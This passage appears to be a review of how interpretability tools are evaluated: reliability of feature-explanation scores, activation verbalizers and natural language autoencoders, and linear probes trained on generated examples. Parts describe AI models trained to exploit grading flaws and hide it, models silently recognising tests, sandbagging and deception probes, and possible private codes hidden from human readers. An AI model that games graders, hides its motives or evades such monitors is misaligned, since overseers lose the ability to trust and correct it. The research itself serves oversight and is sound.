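| Example draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

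Simulation and detection scores were reliable under rewording, but no score was reliable when the corpus or the draw changed. ICC can be low even when scores move little. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but the features' scores were so close together that small changes reordered them.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation came from each source. These are percentages:

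| Target and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
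| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for some of these. In every row, the four procedural choices together mattered more than the SAE design, and corpus and draw together mattered far more than the explainer. A researcher who compares two designs using one corpus and one draw could easily mistake a difference in procedure for a better SAE. The five columns add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between features and do not show how much of a typical score is noise.

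The explainer's small share may partly reflect the study's design, because Van der Ben and colleagues deliberately chose two explainers of similar ability, while their corpora ranged from encyclopedia articles to computer code. A weak explainer and a strong one would probably have differed more. Some of the corpus effect may also be real, since a feature for programming comments should behave differently on Wikipedia. That does not explain the instability between the Pile and ordinary web pages, which are both general collections. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on web pages less than chance would predict.

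### Feature 13746

One of Pythia's features shows what the example draw can do. All five explanations describe formal or technical writing, with an average similarity of 0.883 on a scale where 1 means the same. The simulation scores range from −0.316 to 0.707:

| Draw | Explanation, shortened | Simulation | Purity | Average simulation, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sections of academic papers | −0.316 | 0.778 | 0.206 |
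| 2 | Formal or technical documents | 0.401 | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| 3 | Technical questions, often from forums | 0.707 | 0.556 | 0.522 |
| 4 | Documents such as academic papers | 0.451 | 0.476 | 0.081 |
| 5 | Technical discussions or academic content | −0.155 | 0.276 | −0.124 |

A researcher who saw only the third draw would call the feature well explained, but one who saw only the first would call the explanation worse than useless, unless they looked at purity, which was highest in that draw.

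The explanations differ a little, so they might account for some of the change. This is less likely for another feature, 2208, where the similarity was 0.964. Three of its draws have the same printed explanation, a phrase about algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions, but their simulation scores are 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring.

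Judging by the last column of the table, something common to every feature in a draw probably moved the scores. One possibility is a random seed that picked the same positions from each feature's list of top texts. If chance had affected each of Pythia's 239 features independently, the averages would differ between draws by only a few hundredths, but they range from −0.124 to 0.522. The averages for Apertus follow almost the same pattern across draws (0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128), which would be unlikely to happen by chance in two unrelated models. If the features did share such a cause, the draw may matter less in other evaluations than it did here.

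Subtracting each draw's average removes this common shift, but not all of the variation. Feature 13746's scores still range from −0.522 to 0.370. For feature 2208, the subtraction brings four of the five scores to within 0.14 of one another, but the score from the second draw remains far above them.

The scoring prompt may have added to the noise. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting a value for every token, but their published prompt calls for one number per text. If a score is based on only ten numbers, a useless explanation will often get a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance.

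### Scoring without reading the explanation

The way evaluators construct the test texts can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Each activating text is a 17-token window cut around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak is the ninth token, which is almost always marked. In the inactive texts, the software marks other positions.

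A simple rule, "answer yes if the ninth token is marked", got 97.9% of the items right, averaged over the two kinds of text, while the language models that had read the explanations got 83.8%. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. When the marks in the inactive texts were placed at random instead, the rule got 88.0%. Another rule got 96.9% using only the number of marked tokens, which does not depend on their reconstructed positions.

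Chen found a different shortcut in the data from Bills and colleagues, where each neuron's five most activating texts come first. Predicting that a neuron is active throughout those five texts and inactive in the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut. But the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 is only weak evidence that an explanation identifies the right words.

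To test whether the scorers use the explanations, Chen shuffled them so that each scorer saw explanations belonging to other features. The test texts were natural passages cut at random points, so the position of the peak no longer gave a clue. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both scorers therefore got information from the explanations.

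Chen also tested whether the position clue changes which features look best explained. Jev's scores for 49 features had a rank correlation of 0.732 between the Neuronpedia texts and the natural passages. The average score was higher on the Neuronpedia texts (0.478 against 0.331), but those texts were also shorter and had a different mix of active and inactive examples. Chen found no proof that the clue had reordered the features, though a test with 49 features and one scorer could have missed a partial reordering.

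### The stability check and what it leaves out

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *stability check* before anyone treats a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. Evaluators repeat the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, by default which examples are drawn. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the highest-scoring features in one run should overlap with those in another at least twice as much as chance would predict.

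The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If two top-ten lists share five features, the overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33. For 239 features, the chance level is about 0.02 by van der Ben and colleagues' formula, so this pair would pass easily. In their data, the overlap for simulation under different draws was 0.82 times the chance level for Pythia and 0.97 times for Apertus. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 when either the draw or the corpus changed.

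They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They describe passing the check as a minimum condition, not proof that the explanations are right. If the explainer and scorer both misclassify sharks as mammals, they will make the same mistake in every run, so evaluators also need scorers from other model families and texts that are borderline cases for each description. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation, so readers can see how much the explanation adds.

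On this evidence, neither a single score nor a place on a top-ten list is enough to show that a particular feature represents a particular concept. Small differences between SAE designs are equally doubtful. The broader finding that model-written explanations often contain useful information is much better supported, because scorers lose nearly all of their success when the explanations are shuffled.

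An accurate description of when a feature is active does not show what the target uses it for. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The target could be using it to count sentences or to signal that the next word needs a capital letter. To find out which, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes. Bills and colleagues tried a version of this by replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, but it took too much computation to use widely. When Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons, even those whose explanations had the highest confidence had little or no effect on the behaviour those explanations implied.

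## Models that translate another model's activations into words

Explaining features one at a time leaves researchers with thousands of short labels to piece together. More directly, they can insert the target's activations into a second language model, called a *verbalizer*, and ask it questions about them in plain English. The verbalizer is the generator here, because researchers report its answers as findings about the target.

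Suppose the target model processes a sentence about Marie Curie, and the verbalizer, which receives only the target's activations, outputs "She was born in Poland." The target may have retrieved this fact when it processed her name. Or the sentence may have mentioned Warsaw, and the verbalizer only recovered part of the input. Or the verbalizer may have inferred from the activations that the sentence was about Curie and supplied her birthplace from its own training. The answer is the same in all three cases, but it reflects information stored in the target only in the first.

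In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources. They call information *privileged* if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

### Patchscopes and LIT

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of activations for every token. *Patchscopes*, a method from 2024, uses the activations of a single token:

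1. The target reads a text, and the researchers copy the last token's activations at one layer.
2. The verbalizer reads an unfinished sentence with a placeholder, such as "The official currency of x".
3. The researchers overwrite the placeholder's activations with the copied ones, and the verbalizer completes the sentence.

If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, it needs no extra training, because both models encode information in the same way.

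*Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) copies the activations of every token in the text at one layer and trains the verbalizer on a dataset called LatentQA. In a typical example, the target is told to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to use the target's activations to answer questions about its tone.

### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues first repeated a test that earlier researchers had used to show that these methods work. The target is given a short text that mentions, for example, a country, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker, a dish's country of origin or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

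They added a *no-access baseline*, in which the verbalizer has to answer without seeing the target's internals. Here, an ordinary copy of the same model read the text and the question. The table gives the average accuracy on the six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted the target's knowledge. LIT was not given the text, so it must have got some information from the activations, but the name of the country would have been enough for a high score.

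With Llama 3, LIT beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). This could be a sign of privileged information, but the scoring also favours LIT because it has learned to answer briefly. The baseline sometimes uses up its 20 tokens before answering.

The second experiment tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to answer this way. Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, Llama 3 averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, though LIT did better on the two athlete questions.

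Reconstruction from a single token was less accurate. Answers based on it averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, but the Patchscopes figure combines attempts at many layers. With only one attempt, from the same layer as the reconstruction, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

These results show that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge. It could also be reading the answer directly from the other model's activations, which can contain both the text and facts that model has recalled about it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need facts that only one of the two models has learned.

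### People who do not exist

For this purpose, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target then read only "My name is" and a person's name, and the verbalizer had to supply the attributes. This is a *knowledge-mismatch test*, in which only one of the two models has learned the facts.

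There were three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fictional version, everything is made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
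| Original | Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

LIT's accuracy at naming a person's country was 72% on the original version and 3% on the shuffled version, where the name is no longer a clue. Every score on the fictional version was zero. An evaluator who saw only the original version might have concluded that LIT could read the country from the target's activations 72% of the time.

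Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers for the shuffled target with the original, unshuffled attributes, and 94% of the countries matched. LIT nearly always gave the country that a person's name suggests instead of the one the target had just been taught, such as France for Mohammad Aziz. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer relied on its own knowledge. But the association between names and countries may also have come from the target, because Llama 3 had learned what such names suggest long before it learned the shuffled biographies.

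The zeros on the fictional version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, recalling between 50% and 92% of them, depending on the attribute, when completing sentences about these people. But to answer correctly, the verbalizer needed to produce words such as "Veloria" that were not in its training data. It might be able to identify that an activation represents a country but not which one. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are words the verbalizer was trained on, such as "France".

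### When only the verbalizer knows the facts

Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training the verbalizer on fictional people and leaving the target as an ordinary Llama 3. A faithful verbalizer should get nothing right, because the target has no information about these people. Patchscopes was right on 24% to 50% of the questions, depending on the attribute, and LIT on 12% to 45%.

Some of this could be luck. The set used here had 200 people but at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of answers could often guess correctly. Patchscopes also got many chances. The researchers inserted each activation at all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn, which gave 32 outputs, and counted the question as correct if any of them contained the right answer. If each output were an independent guess among ten equally likely answers, the chance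 of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

A verbalizer that names five different answers out of ten possible ones for each person will include the right answer half the time by chance. Real outputs repeat answers, so the true figure is lower, but guessing could still explain all of the Patchscopes results.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in their shuffled test, where Patchscopes had scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games. They asked a text-only model each question 32 times, without giving it any activations, and again counted a question as correct if any of the outputs was correct. The model scored 19% on both.

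LIT gives only one output per question, so luck explains less of its result. It averaged 27% in the reverse test, while uniform guessing among ten answers would give 10%. Guessing can do better if some answers are common. For example, if 18 of 40 people have the same favourite food, a verbalizer that names that food for everyone scores 45%.

The verbalizer might also have recovered some names from the activations and recalled facts about those people. Before its LIT training, it could recall 93% of the foods and 97% of the sports it had been taught. Researchers can separate recall from guessing by scoring each answer against a randomly chosen person's attributes. The "spicebowl" verbalizer would still score about 45%, while one that recalled facts about individuals would score much lower.

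The verbalizer is still unfaithful when it guesses. The target had never encountered Zephyrball, so when the verbalizer gives that answer, the word must come from the verbalizer's own training. Its wrong answers also come from its training, so the accuracy figures understate how often it attributed its own material to the target.

A related experiment gives a useful comparison. Li and colleagues trained the target on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160 of them, then tested the remaining 40. These are the averages over the six attributes:

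| Target learned the facts | Verbalizer learned fictional facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The first row is from the earlier set of 72 people, so it is not strictly comparable with the other rows. The verbalizers did no better when the target knew the answers than when it did not. This comparison is stronger evidence than the 12% to 50% figures alone, because guessing should help about equally in both conditions.

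The facts may not have been readable in these activations. A simple classifier trained to predict the attributes from the target's activations averaged only 0.25, about the same as LIT. The target had learned to connect the names with the facts, but it may not have retrieved someone's favourite drink while processing "My name is". The experiments are therefore good evidence that verbalizers make things up, but weaker evidence that they cannot read facts that are present in the activations.

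A question's wording can also make a verbalizer answer wrongly. LIT's accuracy fell when Li and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as that the currency "must be" a different one. Harmless rewording lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average, but by far more on some questions.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make verbalizers more general by training them on more varied tasks. They used about a million examples, in which the verbalizer answered questions about the target's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after the activations. They call the resulting verbalizer an *activation oracle*.

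Researchers trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then used it on versions of that model with new knowledge or habits. The oracle had never learned the new facts, so it could not recall them from its own training. In one test, the targets had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. In another test, the target followed hidden instructions written in code. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind, but prompting the target worked better than either.

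Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and shuffled attributes. Accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained verbalizers to about 14% for oracles based on open models. It was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, although more varied training made no clear difference for that model. These figures suggest that oracles can read some knowledge that exists only in the target. Training could also have raised accuracy by teaching the oracles to guess more directly. Giving them activations from a target that had not learned the facts would measure the size of that effect.

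The highest achievable score is also unclear. The target models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have firmly encoded the knowledge.

Even an oracle that uses the activations can report something that the target has not worked out. Anthropic gives the example of a target that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict such traits might combine these clues and answer that the user is Irish, which would be correct but would misrepresent what the target had concluded.

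*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the oracles' training and released a set of tests designed to make text recovery less useful. In one test, the oracle receives activations from the same tokens each time, but the text the target read before them differs. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will give the same answers each time. The test can't rule out text recovery completely, because the activations also carry traces of the earlier text.

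Bauer and colleagues also tried a stronger no-access baseline, a model trained for the same job but given all the text the target had read instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle in one early run, though they consider this too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information, but it would be no better than reading the text for monitoring a model.

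Oracles also answer confidently when they are wrong. Bauer and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. On the secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines whether the level of agreement can be used as the probability that an answer is right. Requiring agreement works well against random mistakes, but it misses the error of a verbalizer that infers "Pakistan" from a name, because the verbalizer will give the same wrong answer all ten times.

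Activations may still contain information that an oracle doesn't report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what researchers can decode from activations and what an oracle puts into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but researchers rarely know what an activation contains. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, proposed a method that does not need such answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text of a few paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target,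 and training reduces the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

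When the main training began with unmodified copies of the target, it was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases, because the verbalizer first learned from Opus's guesses about what the target might be thinking.

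### What a good reconstruction proves

An FVE of 0.7 means that the text carries a lot of information about the activation. A verbalizer that ignored the activation and wrote from its own knowledge could not reach that score, so the objective partly protects against the failure in the reverse PersonaQA test.

But the information may be about the input. If the explanation quoted everything the target had read, the reconstructor could process that text as the target did and rebuild the activation almost perfectly, but the explanation would reveal nothing new. The NLAs sometimes quote the input, though they cannot copy all of a long one because their explanations are limited to about 500 tokens.

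The two models could also develop a private code, in which a phrase means one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. A code based on the choice of content could still survive, as some of the planted signals in the loan summaries did.

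An explanation can also contain false statements and still reconstruct the activations well. For a text about Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check such claims against the input and found a substantial share of them false. That share stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

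People can check claims about the input by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the target model is thinking that way. The error rate for one kind of claim may not apply to the other.

### Planted answers and edited explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a planted-answer test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in how AI systems are graded and to hide this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent with an NLA discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

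This shows that the NLA helped the auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the NLA read the motive from the activations. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned about the grading flaws. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku would show whether it mentions the flaws anyway. However, NLAs for a later layer did not mention the general idea of grading flaws, which suggests that the activations mattered, because earlier research had not found that idea in later layers either.

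The researchers also tested whether edited explanations could change the target's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, an NLA explanation suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta$, to the target's activation:

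$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

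Adding a "mouse" vector could simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the target had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The target's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector. The target then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Neither word refers to odd or even numbers, so the edit seems to have changed how the target treated the reward. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear reliably in the public version of the model.

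Both experiments are good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect the target. They are less direct evidence that the verbalizer's explanations are accurate, because a vector can change what a model does even if the original explanation of the model's plan was wrong.

The same uncertainty affects one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting whether a target recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. But a verbalizer that recovered part of a benchmark question might recognise it as a test even if the target had not. Rewriting the questions to look more realistic tended to lower the measure, but would also make them harder for the verbalizer to recognise. A better check was to add a vector representing "this is a test" to the target's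 activations without changing the prompt, which raised the measure on all six evaluations tried. This shows that the NLA can detect the idea when it is present, but not that it is always right when it reports the idea in an unaltered target.

### Why a copy of the target reads it best

Researchers usually make the verbalizer from a copy of the target, so the two models have nearly the same knowledge. An unrelated verbalizer would make it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer came from, but unrelated models read the target's activations poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, it named the right currency 0% of the time, compared with 79% for a Llama 3 verbalizer. Lack of knowledge explains little of this failure, because Ministral got 85% right when given the text. Li and colleagues say better training might have helped.

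*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds the same pattern in other tasks. The study trained models to describe their own features and the effects of changing their activations or inputs. These models explained themselves more accurately than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. The study presents this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals.

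Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a copy of the target model scores better because of its architecture. The copy already computes with the same kind of activations as the target, while a different model first has to learn how the target's activations correspond to its own. By this argument, the copy's better score shows that it shares the target's internal format, not that the target has a special ability to observe itself or that any particular answer is faithful.

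Singh and colleagues also applied a no-access baseline to claims of self-knowledge. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. The labels described how strongly a model held to a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The models predicted these labels with 42% to 54% accuracy. Simple classifiers given only representations of two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% to 57%, so the task did not require access to the models' internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, no better than they predicted other models'.

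Li and colleagues suggest a test that could work even when the target and the verbalizer are similar models. Researchers would collect questions that the two models answer differently after reading the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it has probably extracted information from them. The answers would need to be hard to guess. Researchers would also give the verbalizer activations from a third model with a different answer from either, to show whether the target's activations move the verbalizer to the target's answer in particular or only make it less certain of its original answer.

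## Detectors trained on examples that another model wrote

A verbalizer answers in free text. A *linear probe* gives a single number instead. It is a simple classifier that reads a target's activations and estimates how likely it is that, for example, the target is lying or a user's request is high-stakes (could lead to serious harm):

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at one layer, often averaged over the tokens of a text. Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier that Li and colleagues used on PersonaQA served a similar purpose. Probes take little extra compute to run because the target computes the activations anyway.

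Real examples of lies and dangerous requests are scarce, so a generator often writes the training examples. Researchers then test the probe on more realistic data. The usual score is *AUROC*, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score below 0.5 (chance) means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

A probe trained on generator-written lies may score only 0.6 on real ones because the generator wrote only false answers to quiz questions, while the real lies are sales claims. The low score therefore doesn't show that the target has no internal representation of lying. A probe can also score 0.99 just by detecting the generator's style, if the generator wrote all the lies and people wrote all the honest replies.

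### The evaluation-data ceiling

To find out whether the target or the training examples caused a low score, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the evaluation data. With *cross-validation*, they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The resulting score estimates the best that a probe trained on the generated examples could do. If it is high, the activations contained the necessary information. A low score may mean that the target lacks the concept, but it could also come from wrong labels or a linear classifier that is too simple.

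Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used this control for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The main target was Gemma 3 27B. Four generators each wrote 600 examples per concept with a general prompt, which gave a definition and one example, and another 600 with a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation data. The table gives the average AUROC of probes trained on 590 of these examples:

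| Concept and prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, general | 0.842 | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.981 |
| High-stakes, detailed | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.981 |
| Harmful, general | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.892 | at least 0.984 |
| Harmful, detailed | 0.857 | 0.907 | 0.896 | 0.905 | at least 0.984 |
| Instruction, general | 0.712 | 0.789 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.980 |
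| Instruction, detailed | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.841 | 0.710 | 0.980 |

With general prompts, the shortfall from the ceiling was 0.08 to 0.14 for high-stakes situations, 0.09 to 0.11 for harmful replies and 0.19 to 0.32 for instructions. Detailed prompts reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.06 for high-stakes situations, but for instructions it still ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the generator. An evaluator with only Nemotron's examples would think that Gemma barely represents whether a reply follows an instruction, whereas an evaluator with only DeepSeek's would think that Gemma represents this quite clearly. No generator was best throughout, and Llama's detailed examples gave the best probe for high-stakes situations but the worst for harmful replies.

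More examples from the same generator do not always help. With Llama's general prompt, the instruction probe scored 0.778 when trained on 80 examples and 0.712 when trained on 590.

### Missing kinds and unrealistic examples

The evaluation data contained four kinds of conversation for high-stakes situations, four for harmful replies and six for instructions. To test whether probes generalize across kinds, Checkervarty trained them on one kind and tested them on the rest. With generated examples, the median AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. With real examples, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. If a generator omits a kind of conversation, a high-stakes probe therefore performs only slightly worse, but an instruction probe performs much worse.

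This also explains most of the difference in how many examples the probes needed. To get half of its total improvement, the median probe needed 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions. Within a single kind, it needed only 7 to 11 for all three.

Probes trained on generated examples can score lower than probes trained on real ones even when the generated examples cover every kind of conversation. When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation, those trained on real examples scored 0.99 or 1.00. Those trained on generated examples levelled off at a median of 0.84 for instructions and about 0.95 for the other concepts. Adding more generated examples did not close this gap, but basing the prompts on samples of the real conversations raised some scores by up to 0.23. The generators had apparently been writing unrealistic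 versions of the right kinds of conversation.

The ceiling is also imperfect, because a probe can learn shortcuts from evaluation data. In one of the six instruction sets, every reply that fails to follow the instruction is a templated refusal. A probe trained on real examples from that set was near chance on the other five. The 0.98 therefore shows that Gemma's activations separate good replies from bad ones within this data, but Gemma may not have a single, general representation of following instructions.

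Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar shortfall for deception. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two insider-trading tasks and on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The probes scored 0.606 to 0.874, compared with 0.869 to 0.950 for probes trained on the test data.

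They then broke the role-play activations down into 100 main directions of variation and searched for the most useful ones. Probes limited to 8 to 15 of these, on average, nearly matched the ceiling on insider-trading reports and sandbagging, even though their weights came only from the role-play data. The training examples contained the right signal, but the ordinary probe relied on clues specific to role-play. The search used labelled test data, so an evaluator who lacks such data could not repeat it. When a language model chose the directions from their descriptions, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

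### Detecting the generator's style

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on certain words, so they had it invent pairs of situations and then write messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples dominated by telltale words. A classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training examples correctly. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" suggested high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" suggested low stakes.

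The probe learned some of GPT-4o's typical vocabulary. It classified a message about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". To find out how much of the probe's success came from vocabulary, they trained a word-based classifier on the same examples and tested both on six outside datasets, most of them containing real text. The probe did far better, with an average AUROC of 0.916, so it had learned more than GPT-4o's typical vocabulary.

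GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, and the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o counts as high stakes. This is less of a worry because the researchers' own labels agreed with GPT-4o's 87% of the time and with one another's 78% of the time. A probe with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at a strict threshold. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes messages, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

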